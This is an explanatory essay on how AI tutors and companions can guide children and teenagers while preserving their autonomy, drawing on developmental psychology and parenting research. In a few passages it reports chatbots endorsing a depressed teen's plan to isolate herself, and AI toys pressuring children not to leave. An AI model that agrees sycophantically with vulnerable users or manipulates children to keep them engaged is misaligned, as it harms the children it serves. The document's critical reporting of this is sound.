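# How AI Tutors and Companions Should Guide Children Without Weakening Their Autonomy

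## Guidance, autonomy and the AI systems children use

Children and teenagers use artificial intelligence (AI) for schoolwork, advice and company. An *AI tutor* is an AI system used to teach or to help with schoolwork. An *AI companion* is an AI system used for friendship, emotional support or personal conversation. Because both definitions depend on use, the same chatbot can be a tutor at one time and a companion at another. Gault reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) that a third of the 15- to 22-year-olds whom Gallup surveyed in 16 countries had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice.

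Help from a person, like help from these systems, can either build a child's ability to manage without it or replace that ability. Psychologists and teachers studied this problem in human helpers long before the systems existed.

### Two requests

A 12-year-old girl tries to add 3/4 and 1/6 by adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers. She gets 4/10 and asks an AI tutor for the right answer. A 15-year-old boy tells an AI companion that his closest friend passed on a secret, and asks whether he should end the friendship. Each system could answer, ask a question in return, or refuse.

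If the tutor tells the girl that the answer is 11/12, her homework is done in a second. She may even learn from the answer if she compares it with her 4/10 and works out where she went wrong. But she can also just copy it, and then she gets no practice at putting both fractions over 12, the one step she cannot do. The tutor can leave that step to her by asking a question such as "Is 4/10 more or less than 3/4?" Adding something to 3/4 cannot make it smaller, and a child who sees this has found her own mistake. If she does not know what the bottom number of a fraction stands for, though, a series of questions will only lead her to guess. Refusing to answer only prevents her from copying from this tutor. She still has 4/10 on the page and can easily ask another chatbot.

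The boy's problem has no known correct answer. A companion's "yes, end it" would rest on one side of the story, and he would face the consequences if it were wrong. The advice might also reflect his own mood. In a tip sheet from Children and Screens, a research nonprofit, the psychologist Anne Maheux warns that makers design AI agents to agree with the user. In the same tip sheet, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark describes posing as a troubled teenager on ten leading chatbots and proposing bad ideas. When he posed as a depressed girl who planned to stay in her bedroom for a month without human contact, nine of the ten supported the plan.

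Questions would serve the boy better in most cases. Asking "What would he have to do for you to trust him again?" might help him realise that he wants an apology more than he wants to end the friendship. But such questions could keep him typing for an hour that he might have spent talking to the friend, and Maheux counts forming and ending relationships among the skills that adolescents have to practise. A refusal would leave him alone with the problem unless the system also suggested someone to talk to. In some cases he needs a plain answer. If the friend has been threatening him, for example, the system should say that he ought to tell an adult before it asks about his feelings.

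### Terms for ability and help

*Self-regulation* means managing one's attention, emotions and behaviour to reach a goal. A child who leaves her phone in the kitchen so she can finish a drawing is regulating herself. She relies on *executive functions*, the mental skills of holding information in mind, resisting impulses and switching between demands. Baking from a recipe takes all three, since the baker has to remember how much flour has gone in, resist eating the batter, and turn from the bowl to the oven when the timer rings.

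Young children cannot do much of this on their own. *Co-regulation* is help from another person in managing emotion or behaviour that a child cannot yet manage alone, as when a father sits beside a sobbing six-year-old and talks quietly until she can explain what happened. This definition covers only help from a person. Whether an AI companion's soothing messages help a teenager in the same way is an open question, and the choice of term should not settle it.

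Help with learning a skill is usually called *scaffolding* when it is temporary and lets a learner do what they cannot yet do alone, like a parent's hand on the saddle of a child's bicycle. *Contingency* means giving more help after a learner fails and less after they succeed, so the amount can change from one minute to the next. The parent grips harder after a wobble and loosens the grip on a straight stretch. *Fading* means withdrawing help over a longer time as the learner becomes able to do without it. Over several weekends, the parent lets go for longer and eventually stays on the bench.

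*Taking over* means doing all or part of a task for a child who was attempting it. A parent who zips up the coat a four-year-old was struggling with has taken over, even if doing so helps them catch a bus. *Unassisted performance* is what a learner can do after the help ends, such as how far a child can ride a bike when nobody holds the saddle. A tutor takes over the fractions problem if it replies "11/12", but scaffolds it if it asks the girl to compare 4/10 with 3/4, provided she can make the comparison.

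### Why autonomy is different from independence

In everyday speech, an autonomous teenager is one who manages alone, and psychologists often used the word that way too. *Measurement of Parental Autonomy Support* (McCurdy, Williams and colleagues, 2020) found that earlier work often failed to distinguish parents who promote independence from parents who help a child act on the child's own reasons.

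*Independence* means doing or deciding something without help, whether or not one endorses it. A boy who walks to school by himself because nobody could take him is independent. *Autonomy* means acting for reasons one endorses, which can include accepting advice or help. A young footballer who asks her coach where to play, and moves to defence because the coach's reasons make sense to her, is acting autonomously. *Autonomy in adolescence* (Beyers, Soenens and Vansteenkiste, 2024) treats reliance on other people as the opposite of independence, and pressure, whether from outside or from one's own guilt, as the opposite of autonomy.

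So a person can be independent without being autonomous, or the reverse. If the 15-year-old ends his friendship without consulting anyone, because he has thought it through and wants out, he is both. If he decides alone because no adult in his life has time for him, he is independent but has little autonomy. If he asks his sister, finds her reasons convincing and follows them, he is relying on her but still acting autonomously. If he does as she says because she will sulk otherwise, he is neither independent nor autonomous.

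Adolescents' reasons for deciding alone or relying on their parents are linked to how they fare. In a study that Beyers and colleagues review, Van Petegem and colleagues asked 707 Belgian adolescents, aged 14 to 20, who decided about 20 matters such as clothes, friends and smoking, and why. Those who relied on their parents willingly reported higher well-being (a standardised coefficient of 0.29, where 0 means no association) and less problem behaviour. Deciding alone, considered apart from the reasons for it, was associated with more problem behaviour (0.33). Adolescents who acted under pressure did worse whether they decided alone or relied on their parents. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the well-being of 573 Chinese tenth-graders was significantly linked to their reasons, but not to how much they decided alone.

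These findings are correlations from questionnaires. A teenager who is already in trouble may shut his parents out, which would produce the same link between deciding alone and problem behaviour. Independence and autonomy also tend to occur together. Kins and colleagues studied 224 Belgians in their early twenties and found that those who had left home were more likely to be living as they had chosen. They were also happier, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for choice. All of this evidence concerns families. Applying it to chatbots is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a boy can follow a chatbot's advice for good or bad reasons, just as he can follow his sister's.

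### Structure, control and leaving a child alone

*Structure* means clear expectations, limits and information that help a child act competently, such as "Be home by nine. The last bus leaves at 8:40, and if you miss it, ring me." *Psychological control* is pressure through guilt, shame or withdrawal of affection, as in "Go out, then, if that's how much you care about this family." People confuse the two because both can end with a teenager at home by nine. The first parent gives him information he can use to plan his evening, but the second only makes a parent's affection depend on his staying home. Psychological control can occur without a rule, since the second parent formally leaves the choice to him.

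*Autonomy support* is guidance that takes the child's view seriously, gives reasons and offers real choices. A parent might tell a child who hates piano practice, "I know you're sick of this piece. The recital is on Saturday, so it needs some work. Do you want to do it before dinner or after?" Autonomy support is compatible with structure, since the parent still requires the child to practice. Soenens, Vansteenkiste and Van Petegem (2015) define autonomy-supportive parenting as support for acting willingly, and contrast it with controlling parenting.

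On that definition, leaving a child alone is not autonomy support. The parent at the piano had to notice how the child felt, find a reason and think of a real choice, and a parent who stays silent does none of this. Some parents go further and pressure a child to be independent. Beyers and colleagues give the example of a parent who snaps, "I cannot be available for you all the time!" Such pressure may not even produce independence. In a study of 658 Belgian and Greek adolescents, Fousiani and colleagues found that children whose fathers promoted independence decided more for themselves only when those fathers also supported the children's own reasons. A tutor that says only "try it yourself" is closer to the snapping parent than to the one at the piano. The 12-year-old cannot use this independence, because she does not know what was wrong with 4/10.

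### The systems in use in late 2026

Four kinds of system matter here. Products within each kind vary, and the table gives the usual pattern.

| System | Purpose | Memory | Who starts the conversation | How the maker earns money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School tutor | Explanation and practice in school subjects | Often a record of the pupil's work and errors | Pupil or teacher | Schools or parents pay for a licence, subscription or device |
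| General chatbot | Almost any question or task | Depends on product and settings; many carry details between chats | Usually the user | Subscriptions, and in some products advertising |
| Companion app | Friendship, romance, emotional support | Personal details kept from one session to the next | User or app | Mostly subscriptions and extras inside the app |
| Talking toy | Play and conversation, often from age 3 | Some toys keep what a child has told them | Child or toy | The sale price, sometimes with a monthly fee |

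Some tutors are built into dedicated devices, such as the learning tablets that some Chinese families buy. *Building AI Literacy at Home* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how these tablets guide a child through problems, analyse errors, draw up study plans and let parents follow progress. General chatbots accept a much wider range of requests. Ying Xu, who studies children and AI at Harvard, says in *The Impact of AI on Children's Development* (Anderson, 2024) that children most often turn to AI agents for information, such as what is inside a volcano or how to solve a math problem.

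The boundary between a chatbot and a companion is hard to draw. The New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that simulates a sustained human relationship by doing three things together: it retains information from earlier sessions, asks emotional questions that the user did not prompt, and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A general chatbot might therefore fall outside the law even though it is a companion to the 15-year-old when he asks it about his friend.

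Talking toys reach the youngest users. A coalition of child safety groups counted more than 50 on Amazon's US site in November 2026, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One, a plastic bunny for children as young as 3, has a chatbot that costs $4.99 a month. Two others listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund, the consumer group that tested the toys, points out that the models inside them are meant for adults. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a good toy is 90% kid and 10% toy, which AI toys often break. A talking bear can supply much of the story that a child playing with a wooden block would have to invent.

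An AI system's memory can support or undermine a child's ability. A tutor with no record of last week's errors has little basis for reducing its help. In a companion, a long memory makes the exchange feel more like friendship. Children and Screens reports Maheux's view that young people might become less attached to companions that did not remember everything from past conversations. The White Hatter's *When the Teddy Bear Talks Back* (2026) explains to parents that some toys also remember what a child tells them and adjust their replies.

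Two toys in PIRG's 2025 tests at times discouraged testers from leaving when they said they had to go, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A toy that does this pressures the child without setting a limit or giving useful information, and in a parent the same behaviour would come close to psychological control. A monthly fee gives the maker a commercial motive, because it earns more from a child who keeps coming back. A maker that sells a toy once has less to gain from long use. School licences create a different problem, since a school that judges a tutor by how much homework gets finished will be content with one that does the homework for the child.

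### Today's result and tomorrow's ability

Help affects both the work a child produces today and how well the child later performs without help, compared with how they would have performed had they practised another way. These effects need to be measured separately because the same help can improve the work and weaken the child's ability. Xu told Anderson that there was fairly robust evidence that students write better essays with ChatGPT, and that the question was whether they could still write better ones without it. In a high-school mathematics trial, students who had a chatbot during practice did better than their classmates on the practice work, but worse in an exam without it.

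Xie and colleagues interviewed ten parents from seven Chinese families, and one observed that even children who do badly in exams now hand in perfect homework. This does not show that AI made anyone worse at exams, since those children may have struggled before. But perfect homework hides their difficulties from the teacher, who then has no reason to step in.

Too little help also does harm. If nobody corrects the 12-year-old, she will practise the mistake of adding tops and bottoms in all ten problems on the sheet. Xu defends what she calls productive struggle, the time a student spends stuck on a problem and building an understanding of it, and she regards the right amount of help as unsettled. But in her own studies of younger children, a smart speaker read stories aloud, paused to ask questions and gave small hints. Those children understood the stories better and learned more words than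 children who only listened. Withholding help is therefore not a safe default for a designer who is unsure what to do.

Success also means something different for each request. The girl needs independence in one narrow skill, adding fractions, because algebra depends on it, and a short test next week would show whether she can do it without a tutor. The boy has no test coming, so his ability will show in how he handles the next quarrel, perhaps months from now. He may reasonably go on asking people for advice all his life, but he needs to be able to weigh it and make a decision he can stand behind.

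## How self-regulation develops in childhood and adolescence

A newborn cannot calm down without help, while many 17-year-olds can plan a month of revision. *Development and socialization of self-regulation from infancy to adolescence* (2023), a survey of 136 reviews and meta-analyses, traces the change from regulation that infants mostly share with their caregivers to independent regulation that is still adjusted to other people, so even teenagers who regulate themselves still need others. The girl who got 4/10 for her fractions has been through most of the steps by age 12, and her homework depends on all of them.

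### From comfort to instructions

Parents begin adjusting their gaze, voice and touch to their baby's distress within hours of birth, according to *Parental and infant predictors of infant anger and fear reactivity*. *Maternal perinatal depression and infant self-regulation* reports that for the first two or three months, babies can do little more than rely on reflexes, suck their thumbs and cry for an adult. Later in the first year, they can look away from whatever upsets them, and they use happier sounds to try to engage their parents. Between about 9 and 18 months, they gain more control over their attention and start checking a parent's face to see whether something unfamiliar, such as a strange dog, is safe.

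*An Applied Contextual Model for Promoting Self-Regulation Enactment Across Development* (Murray, Rosanbalm and colleagues, 2019) divides co-regulation into emotional support, changes to the surroundings that make fewer demands on the child, and coaching in self-regulation skills. When a baby cries, her father can hold her and turn off the television, but she is too young to be coached. When she is six and crying over a page of sums, he can put an arm round her, cover everything but the top row, and show her how to take a breath and start with the easiest sum. She needs less help as she grows up, but Murray and colleagues think some outside support stays useful at least into young adulthood.

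The evidence that early comfort builds later self-control is mostly correlational. *Studying caregiver-infant co-regulation in dynamic, diverse cultural contexts* summarises research in which prompt, sensitive responses predicted fewer emotional and behavioural problems, and harsh or withdrawn care predicted more. But parents and children share genes, so a calm father's daughter may be calm because of what she inherited rather than how he comforted her. *Learning to control through culture* also points out that most of the research comes from communities unlike those where most of the world's children live.

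Around their first birthday, children begin to regulate their behaviour partly in response to what others say. The psychologist Claire Kopp proposed a timetable in 1982 in which children can comply with simple requests at 12 to 18 months. By 24 months, they can wait when asked and begin to keep a rule when nobody is watching. At about three, they can adapt their behaviour as the situation changes.

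*The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life* (Kochanska, Coy and Murray, 2001) reports a study of 108 children in Iowa, observed at 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In one task, the mother asked her child to put away toys that covered the floor. In the other, she told the child not to touch a shelf of very attractive toys. Observers distinguished willing compliance, in which a child took on the task as her own and moved from pile to pile without prompting, from half-hearted compliance, which lasted only as long as the mother kept prompting.

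Children found it much easier to hold back than to keep going with a task. At 14 months they willingly left alone the shelf they had been told not to touch in 40% of the intervals observers coded, and at 45 months in 85%. Over the same period, willing tidying rose only from 14% to 29%, while half-hearted tidying rose from 14% to 32%. Homework is like tidying because it is tedious and the child has to keep going. A six-year-old who can wait to eat a slice of birthday cake may still be unable to finish a page of sums unless her father stays at the table.

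When the children were 33 and 45 months old, the researchers also had each mother ask her child to finish tidying alone while she went into the next room for five minutes. At 45 months, children who had complied willingly in her presence did better at this (a correlation of 0.43), but half-hearted compliance was unrelated to how well they did (−0.04). The link between willing compliance and behaviour when alone held after the researchers accounted for how forcefully the mothers had used their power. A parent therefore cannot tell from a tidy floor alone whether the child complied willingly.

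These families were nearly all White, had two parents at home and had volunteered, and the study does not show what made some children willing to comply. Willingness was related to temperament, as children who were better at suppressing a first impulse in games also complied more willingly, mainly with the ban on the shelf.

### Talking oneself through a task

At about two or three, children begin to talk aloud to themselves while they play and work. The psychologist Jean Piaget, who described this *private speech* in the 1920s, thought it showed a failure to adapt their speech to a listener. Lev Vygotsky thought it marked the point at which children start to take over control of their behaviour from adults. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes his account, in which an adult first guides the child with words. The child then uses similar words aloud to guide herself,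 and in time the words become silent and abbreviated. Vygotsky and his student Alexander Luria held that using language this way reorganises abilities the child had before she could speak.

A six-year-old girl is doing sums when her father says, "Look at the sign first. Is it plus or minus?" A few months later, while he is in the kitchen, she mutters "sign first, minus" as she works. At nine she checks the sign silently, because her father's question has become part of how she does sums.

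Much of the evidence fits this account. Private speech is common between three and eight and peaks at about five. After that, whispers and silent lip movements gradually replace it. Children talk to themselves more when a puzzle is harder. In one experiment that Alderson-Day and Fernyhough review, children had to move rings between pegs to match a pattern. They solved fewer puzzles when they had to keep saying something irrelevant, which blocks silent speech, than when they had to tap a foot. Performance fell most among the children who normally talked to themselves the most. The pattern appeared only when the experimenters told the children to plan ahead, so inner speech seems to matter for planning rather than for moving the rings.

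Psychologists have often dated the change to silent speech at about seven, but a sharp switch at that age is doubtful. From about seven, children who memorise a row of pictures start to mix up things whose names sound alike, which suggests that they are silently repeating the names. But when Jarrold and Citroen tested children from five to nine, the effect grew with age even in conditions that did not call for repetition, and they argued that a gradual improvement in memory could explain it. Many schoolchildren and adults still talk aloud to themselves. In a comparison of ages 5 to 17, only the five-year-olds did better on the tasks when they talked aloud more.

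Children also use private speech for make-believe and to practice conversation. Three- and four-year-olds comment aloud more when somebody else is in the room. Because a child may mutter just to keep herself company, or plan hard without making a sound, a teacher or program that uses muttering to judge how much help a child needs will often be wrong.

Executive functions grow quickly over the same years. Murray and colleagues report steep gains between ages three and five in holding information in mind, waiting and stopping a response, followed by notable growth until about seven and a steadier period up to ten. In *Executive Function and Language Expression in Preschool Children*, Liang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report positive links between these skills and language in 1,694 Taiwanese children followed from age three to six. By nine or ten, a child can usually organise a simple, routine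 job such as a nightly worksheet and keep track of progress, but Murray and colleagues still want an adult nearby to set the time, coach and follow up if the sheet stays blank.

### From pressure to interest

A child who can do her homework also needs a reason to do it. *Self-determination theory*, developed by the American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, orders reasons by how much the person endorses them. In this theory, *internalisation* means taking on a rule or value from other people and making it one's own.

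Suppose the girl, now 12, does her ten fractions because her father will otherwise keep her phone. The theory calls this *external regulation*, and it lasts about as long as he can withhold the phone. If nobody threatens her but she would feel guilty or stupid about a blank sheet, this is *introjected regulation*. The pressure now comes from inside her, and she may work hard, but she does it to avoid those feelings.

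With *identified regulation*, she still finds fractions dull, but she wants to follow next year's algebra and accepts that she needs them for it. With *integrated regulation*, that reason also fits with the other things she cares about. For instance, she might want to become a vet and would rather understand a dose than copy it from a chart. With *intrinsic motivation*, she is interested in fractions themselves. She wonders why a third never comes out evenly as a decimal, and keeps dividing after she has finished the worksheet.

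On this scale, motivation first counts as autonomous when a child studies because they want to understand algebra. Studying out of guilt does not count, which is why psychological control can make a child diligent but leave them with little autonomy. Points and streaks in a learning app are also external regulation, even if they seem fun.

Children do not have to move through these kinds of reason in order. A girl fascinated by numbers can end up working only for marks. Nor does every task have to become interesting. Few people enjoy brushing their teeth, but endorsing the reason for it is enough to keep them doing it. According to the theory, children take over a reason more readily when they have some say in what they do, feel able to do it, and feel close to the person who asks. The Iowa results are consistent with this, since only willing compliance was associated with tidying up when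 alone, but results from toddlers with toys may not apply to a 12-year-old with a worksheet.

### How parents and children change each other

If a father offers his daughter choices and she concentrates well, she may have learned to concentrate by being given choices, or it may be easier to offer choices to a child who already concentrates well. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by measuring both people several times and checking whose behaviour predicts a later change in the other's.

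*Transactional Linkages Between Parenting Behaviors and Child Executive Functions and Self-Regulation* (Khurana, Leonard and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the US Study of Early Child Care and Youth Development, which enrolled 1,364 families in 1991 and still had 1,009 when the children were 15. At each stage, researchers filmed mother and child together, first with toys, later solving problems, and at 15 discussing something they disagreed about. Observers who knew nothing about the pair rated the mother's autonomy support, warmth and hostility. The children took tests of working memory (holding information in mind) and impulse control, and the mothers rated their children's self-regulation on items such as "controls temper in conflict situations".

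The method compares each family with itself. It tests whether a child scored above their own average after a period in which their mother was more supportive than her own average. A mother's usual level of support therefore does not affect the result. A coefficient of 0.27 means that one standard deviation more support than usual was associated with a later score about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

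*Bidirectional Relationship between Positive Parenting Behavior and Children's Self-Regulation* (Wang and Gai, 2024) followed children from four kindergartens in a Chinese city, testing them three times at six-month intervals from the age of about three and a half. The children had to do the opposite of what came naturally, such as saying "night" to a picture of the sun or touching their toes when told to touch their head. Parents described their own behaviour in a questionnaire. The table gives the main results of both studies.

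| Study, measures and interval | Parent's behaviour predicting the child's later score | Child's score predicting the parent's later behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Khurana and colleagues: autonomy support and impulse control, early to middle childhood | 0.27 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Autonomy support and working memory, early to middle childhood | 0.24 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Hostility and impulse control, early to middle childhood | −0.20 | −0.09 |
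| Autonomy support and impulse control, middle childhood to 15 | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Warmth and mother-rated self-regulation, middle childhood to 15 | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.11 |
| Wang and Gai: autonomy support and impulse control, first six months | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Autonomy support and impulse control, second six months | near 0 (not significant) | near 0 (not significant) |

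Early autonomy support thus predicted later executive functions in both countries. The American coefficients call for some caution, because Khurana and colleagues tested 36 such paths and found six significant, when chance alone would produce about two. The figure for working memory was 0.53 before they adjusted for income, the mother's depressive symptoms, and the child's sex and ethnicity, so family circumstances account for a good part of the unadjusted link.

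Mothers who gave more autonomy support early on tended to rate their children's self-regulation higher at 15, with a correlation of 0.31. But changes in a mother's use of any of the three kinds of parenting did not predict later changes in her ratings. Genes might explain this pattern, or habits the family had formed before filming began at age two.

Parental influence faded in both studies, but it may not have disappeared. In the American data, impulse-control scores at 15 hardly correlated with scores in middle childhood (0.07), so parenting had little chance of predicting them. In the Chinese study, only 84 of the original 320 children remained, and scores had bunched near the top by the last test. Wang and Gai also cite a study in which parents' rules and structure predicted fewer self-regulation problems in adolescents eight months later. Khurana and colleagues took their last measurement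 several years after the previous one, long enough for such an effect to appear and fade.

Children influenced their parents in both studies. American children with better impulse control later faced slightly less hostility from their parents, and those with better self-regulation in middle childhood received slightly more warmth at 15. In China, children's impulse control predicted more structure from their parents six months later (0.30), but structure did not significantly predict impulse control. Parents may find it easier to run a home by rules when a child can follow them. Wang and Gai also describe a 2014 study by Vansteenkiste and colleagues, which found that children with more external motives later received less autonomy support.

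Children's difficult behavior tends to make adults respond less helpfully, though the effects are small. Adults are likely to make more threats to a girl who does her fractions only when threatened, and a parent is likely to become impatient with a child who loses her temper. These children most need patient help, but a helper who merely reacts to their behavior will tend to give them less of it.

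### What changes in adolescence

Between about 11 and 14, the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and control, goes through a second burst of development, and attention and problem-solving improve. But Murray and colleagues report that the systems that drive reward-seeking are stronger at this age than those that support control, and that stress provokes larger reactions. Schoolwork also gets harder, and young people spend more time with friends and less with adults who supervise them.

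By 15 or 16, adolescents match adults on many measures of thinking, but they still handle strong emotion less well, particularly among friends. The presence of peers raises their arousal and changes how they see risks and rewards. A boy whose friend passed on a secret may weigh the friendship sensibly on a Sunday morning, yet end it in one message at midnight while three classmates are typing in the group chat, even though he has learned nothing new about his friend. Murray and colleagues recommend that adults steer decisions towards calm moments and help older teenagers think through hard choices in advance. Friends can also help by encouraging and challenging him, but Murray and colleagues warn against expecting one teenager to keep another steady.

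Adolescents also start to work out what kind of person they want to be, a task the psychoanalyst Erik Erikson called identity. When the boy decides what to do about his friend, he is also deciding how much loyalty he expects from people and whether he would have kept the secret himself. If someone else told him what to do, he could settle the friendship without answering those questions.

The wish for privacy grows too. At nine he might have told his mother everything, but at 15 he may tell her about a quarrel without saying what the secret was. Such privacy need not be a sign of trouble, because a doubt or a crush is easier to think about when nobody will bring it up at home. But his mother can help only with the part of the problem she knows about.

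Young people take over decisions gradually, and Murray and colleagues set out what adults might do at each age. From 6 to 10, adults give children time and space to make some choices about their own interests. From 11 to 14, they solve social and school problems together with the child and limit risks. From 15 to 17, they help when needed and steer the teenager towards risks that are safe to take. From 18 to 25, they act more like consultants on important choices. This advice draws on developmental research, and the ages are approximate. The stakes also matter at any age, since a bad choice about getting into a car can do a 13-year-old far more harm than a winter in the wrong coat.

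There is good reason to think that young people can be given control too early. Beyers and colleagues report a link between deciding alone and problem behaviour, which fits this view, though either could lead to the other. Early adolescence also combines strong reward-seeking with less supervision. Some mistakes damage the ability needed to recover from them. Substance use, for example, can cause lasting brain changes that interfere with self-regulation. But neither Beyers and colleagues nor Murray and colleagues describe an experiment that gave some teenagers control sooner than others, so this work can't establish a safe age for doing so.

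### What this asks of a helper

Self-regulation improves with practice and teaching. Murray and colleagues draw on a review of 299 programmes that tried to strengthen it. In the two-thirds of studies that had control groups, children's self-regulation improved by a small to medium amount on average, though some programmes had no effect. Rigorous experiments have not supported an older theory that self-control runs down with use. If true, that theory would have been a reason to spare children the effort of controlling themselves.

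Ordinary stress can teach a child to solve problems and cope, but stress that overwhelms her skills can disrupt the development of self-regulation when no adult is there to support her. The girl working on fractions may benefit from being stuck for ten minutes if she has some way forward, but probably not from being stuck all evening and ending up in tears.

Feedback should take a form that a child can later use on herself. This follows from Vygotsky's account, not from a trial. The answer "11/12" helps with only one sum, but she can mutter "Are the pieces the same size?" over the next one and eventually ask it without words. Murray and colleagues say coaching works only if the child feels respected and understood by the person giving it. If they are right, a program that asks exactly the same question may not have the same effect, and we cannot tell from research on parents whether it does.

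At some point the helper also has to stop helping. A father who has sat beside his daughter every evening for a year knows what she can do with him there, but he has to go into the next room, as the mothers in Iowa did, to find out whether she can manage without him.

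## Autonomy-supportive and controlling parenting

The way the father asks his daughter to start her fractions may affect how she feels about the work after he has left the table. Self-determination theory explains this through three psychological needs that Deci and Ryan regard as common to all people. *Autonomy* is the need to feel that one's actions are one's own, *competence* is the need to feel capable of what one is trying to do, and *relatedness* is the need to feel close to other people and accepted by them.

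A single remark can frustrate all three needs, as Chen, Soenens and colleagues (2016) explain in *Where Do the Cultural Differences in Dynamics of Controlling Parenting Lie?* Suppose a father tells his daughter that her marks have let him down. She feels pressured to work, which frustrates her need for autonomy. She may also conclude that he cares about her only when she does well, and that she is bad at maths. According to Vasquez, Patall and colleagues (2015), in *Parent Autonomy Support, Academic Achievement, and Psychosocial Functioning*, the theory has traditionally given autonomy a special place because, without it, feeling capable and accepted should not improve motivation. On this view, a girl who knows she is good at fractions and is sure of her father's love would still work half-heartedly if he dictated every step.

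### Two dimensions instead of one scale

Self-determination theory treats autonomy support and control as two separate dimensions, and a parent can be high or low on each, because a parent who stops making threats does not necessarily start listening. One mother might ask for her son's opinion about which subjects to take, then refuse to speak to him for two days when he picks subjects she disapproves of. Another might do neither because she hardly talks to her son about school.

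The theory also predicts that autonomy support mainly raises well-being, while control mainly causes distress. If so, a father who stops using guilt may make his daughter less miserable, but he will also have to support her autonomy for her to thrive.

The invented sentences below show how different parents might respond when a 15-year-old comes home with a lower mark than he expected.

| Approach | What the parent might say |
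|---|---|
| Autonomy support with structure | "You thought that test had gone well, so this must be a let-down. The next one builds on the same topics, so you'll need to go over them. Which do you want to start with?" |
| Structure alone | "An hour of maths every evening until the next test." |
| Control through guilt | "After all I've given up for your education, this is how you repay me." |
| Control through threats | "You'll study every night this week or I'm taking your phone." |
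| Permissiveness | "Oh well. Do whatever you like about it." |

The supportive parent still expects the child to study. Stating only the rule gives him no reason to adopt it as his own, and the remark about sacrifice doesn't even include an instruction.

Researchers disagree about what counts as psychological control. Many limit the term to guilt, shame and withdrawn affection, and use "controlling parenting" for all kinds of pressure. In *Disentangling Autonomy-Supportive and Psychologically Controlling Parenting*, Bradshaw, Duineveld and colleagues (2024) also count threats and harsh punishment as psychological control, so their results cover both controlling parents in the table.

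### How researchers measure what parents do

Most studies ask children how their parents behave. In *Longitudinal Association between Maternal Autonomy Support and Controlling Parenting*, Tanaka, Tamura and colleagues (2023) asked 408 Japanese adolescents, aged nearly 14 on average, to rate 24 statements from 1 to 7. Twelve statements concern autonomy support, including whether parents explained why they forbade certain things. The other twelve concern control, such as "My parents insisted that I always be better than others." The mothers rated the same statements about themselves, and the researchers told each pair not to look at each other's answers.

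Mothers and children agreed only modestly about the mothers' parenting, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.39. On average, mothers rated themselves less favorably than their children did, as slightly more controlling (2.51 against 2.23) and slightly less supportive. Adolescents who reported more support tended to report less control, but the correlation was −0.52, and it would be much closer to −1 if support and control were opposite ends of one scale.

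Other researchers film families and have trained observers rate them, or ask adolescents to imagine a parent speaking in a particular way. Observers' ratings do not depend on the child's mood or memory, but observers may miss how much a mother's silence means to her son. In an imagined scene, every participant gets the same words from the parent, but without the family history that would give those words their meaning at home.

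### What 238 studies found about well-being

Bradshaw and colleagues combined 238 studies of more than 126,000 people in 38 countries. Autonomy support correlated 0.30 with well-being (satisfaction with life, vitality and positive feelings), and psychological control correlated 0.26 with ill-being (depression, anxiety and negative feelings).

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that is associated with the other, here about 9% for support and 7% for control. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.30 means that about 60 of every 100 children with above-average support also have above-average well-being, compared with about 40 of every 100 with below-average support. This difference matters across a population, but it is a poor predictor of how any one child will fare, and many children with controlling parents are happy.

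Supportive parents also tend to be less controlling, so part of each dimension's correlation with the outcomes could be due to the other dimension. For example, support might look beneficial only because supportive parents rarely use guilt. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore put both kinds of parenting and both outcomes into a single statistical model, called a one-stage model, to estimate what each dimension predicts when the other is held constant.

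| Link | Simple correlation | With the other dimension held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy support and well-being | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Autonomy support and ill-being | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Psychological control and ill-being | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Psychological control and well-being | −0.18 | −0.07 (not significant) |

The results fit the theory. Support still predicted well-being when control was held constant, and it predicted well-being more strongly than it predicted the absence of distress. Control had no clear link to well-being when support was held constant.

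However, only 36 of the 238 studies measured both support and control, and only 13 measured all four variables, so this separation rests on less evidence than the full set of studies. The model uses every study by estimating the missing links from the available ones. For the link between support and well-being, about 91% of the variation in results came from something other than chance differences between samples, so 0.30 is the average of a broad range.

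The link between autonomy support and well-being was stronger in adolescents aged 12 to 18 (0.34) than in adults (0.23). Bradshaw and colleagues found only four studies of this link in children aged 11 or under, too few to estimate its strength. They found more evidence on control, which correlated with ill-being at 0.28 in children, 0.27 in adolescents and 0.26 in adults. At primary-school age, the harm associated with control is therefore better documented than the benefit associated with support. The link between control and ill-being was somewhat stronger in samples with more girls.

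Bradshaw and colleagues report on how children feel, and a happy child may still be unable to finish a worksheet without help. They did not look for studies of executive functions or willing compliance.

### School results and the skills behind them

Vasquez and colleagues address that question more directly. They combined 36 studies that related parents' autonomy support to school achievement, motivation and other outcomes from preschool to college. Twenty of the studies measured achievement through marks or tests, and its average correlation with autonomy support was about 0.12. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 54 of every 100 pupils with above-average support would also have above-average results. Individual correlations ranged from −0.33 to 0.50. On average, autonomy support was more strongly correlated with psychological health than with achievement or any other outcome they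 examined.

Parental support may do more to help pupils accept the reasons for studying than to make them interested in it. Vasquez and colleagues' meta-analysis included two samples of high-school students from a study by Chirkov and Ryan. In these samples, parental support correlated 0.38 and 0.47 with identified regulation, which means studying because one accepts the reason for it, but only 0.14 and 0.16 with finding the work interesting. The girl's father may therefore not need to make fractions interesting to her. But these results come from one study, in which students reported both their parents' behaviour and their own motives.

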